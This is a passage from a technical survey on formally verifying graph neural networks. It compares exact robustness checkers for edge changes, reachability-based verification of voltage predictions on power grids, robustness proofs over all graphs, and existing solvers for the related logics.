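| CiteSeer, mean | 13,248 | 13,234 (0.09 s) | 11,708 (14 s) |

The averages understate GNNev's disadvantage because they leave out unsolved cases. On ENZYMES, with one rival class and both additions and deletions, RobLight solved 3,385 of 3,600 cases and SCIP-MPNN solved 672.

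RobLight can also compute the largest budget for which a node is robust. For 580 of the 2,708 nodes in Cora, deleting one well-chosen edge was enough to change the class that the network with sums assigned to the node.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev but note that it handles only changes to edges. It also produces no certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check, whereas methods based on mixed-integer programming allow one. Such a check would be useful because a solver can wrongly report that a system has no solution, which would make a vulnerable node appear robust. Lu and colleagues excluded a version of SCIP-MPNN that runs on Gurobi for this reason.

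Both tools are still limited to small networks. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and a width of 32.

### Changing features on a power grid

If only the features change, methods for ordinary neural networks are easier to adapt. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, present GNNV, a tool that keeps the graph fixed and varies the numerical features of its nodes and edges. Their main application is power grids, where the nodes are generators and loads and the edges are transmission lines. They use GNNV to try to prove that every voltage the neural network predicts stays within a safe range.

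GNNV replaces intervals with sets that preserve linear relations between values. Suppose the third neighbour's value in the small example can vary between 0 and 3. Then s = 4.5 + 1.5α, with α between −1 and 1, and the score s − 1 is 3.5 + 1.5α. These differ by 1 for every α, so class A always wins, even though the intervals overlap. Addition and multiplication by weights preserve this form exactly. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative does not, so GNNV replaces its output with a slightly larger set. The tool is therefore sound but incomplete, and some checks end without a result.

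For a grid with 118 nodes, GNNV proved 91.5% of the predicted voltages safe when power values varied by 0.1%, and 76.8% when they varied by 1%. The 1% check took 17 seconds per graph. Letting the line parameters vary by 1% as well lowered these percentages by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The paper's description casts doubt on these figures. It defines robustness for independent changes at every node, but builds the input set with a single coefficient α per feature, shared by all nodes. This set contains only changes that shift a feature at all nodes together. If the program works this way, the proofs cover fewer changes than the definition requires.

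### One graph or all graphs

A robustness check needs no specification, since it only compares the network's answers on altered versions of a graph with its answer on the original. It therefore does not show that the original answer was right. It also covers only one node in one graph. If new papers join a citation graph, the user must repeat the check for every node those papers can influence.

A proof about all graphs also covers future ones, but it needs a specification and a decidable class of networks. Even then, the proof can be much harder to find. Chernobrovkin and colleagues showed that, with a readout, the problem is NEXP-complete or coNEXP-complete even for quantized networks.

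The two can be combined by asking whether a network is robust at every node of every graph. GP² can express this question for local networks with truncated ReLU. A second relation E′ describes the graph after the attack, and the condition #y[E(x,y) ∧ ¬E′(x,y)] ≤ 1 allows each node to lose at most one outgoing edge. The question is then whether the network can accept a node under E and reject it under E′.

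But if the attacker may also add edges, hardly any network is robust in this sense. Suppose a local network accepts a node in one graph and rejects a node with the same colours in another. We can merge these two nodes into a single node v and keep all the other nodes of both graphs. We start with only the edges of the first graph, delete them one at a time, and then add the edges of the second one at a time. The network accepts v at the start and rejects it at the end, so at some point a single edge changes the answer. This argument applies to every local network except those that ignore the edges. Robustness is therefore a useful requirement for particular graphs, or for graphs that a specification singles out, but not for all graphs at once.

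### Solvers for the logics themselves

Using these logics to prove that a network meets a specification on every graph would require a program that decides satisfiability for GP² or a similar logic. A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no such program for GP² or Presburger modal logic. The search did not cover the wider web or the many reasoners for description logics.

A direct implementation of the published algorithms would probably be impractical. For a network with two hidden layers of width 32, encoded with a single relation and one colour for each of the 64 hidden entries, Lu and Tan's bound for possibly infinite models is 2^264 checks.

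The closest program the search found is COOL 2, which Görlitz, Hausmann and colleagues (2023) describe as the only reasoner for the graded μ-calculus. This logic compares the number of successors with fixed numbers, and its recursion lets formulas describe infinite paths. One family of test formulas requires at least n successors with property p and at least n without p, but at most n with property q and at most n−1 without q. The first two conditions require at least 2n successors and the last two allow at most 2n−1, so these formulas are unsatisfiable.

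COOL 2 treats satisfiability as a game between a player who tries to build a model and one who tries to show that none exists. A separate component decides whether a single node can have successors that meet all its conditions. In theory, the algorithm also works for linear inequalities between numbers of successors and runs in exponential time. But Görlitz and colleagues implemented this component only for ordinary modal logic and for comparing counts with fixed numbers. To compare the numbers of green and red successors, COOL 2 would need a new component that solves linear inequalities, and it would still count only outgoing edges.
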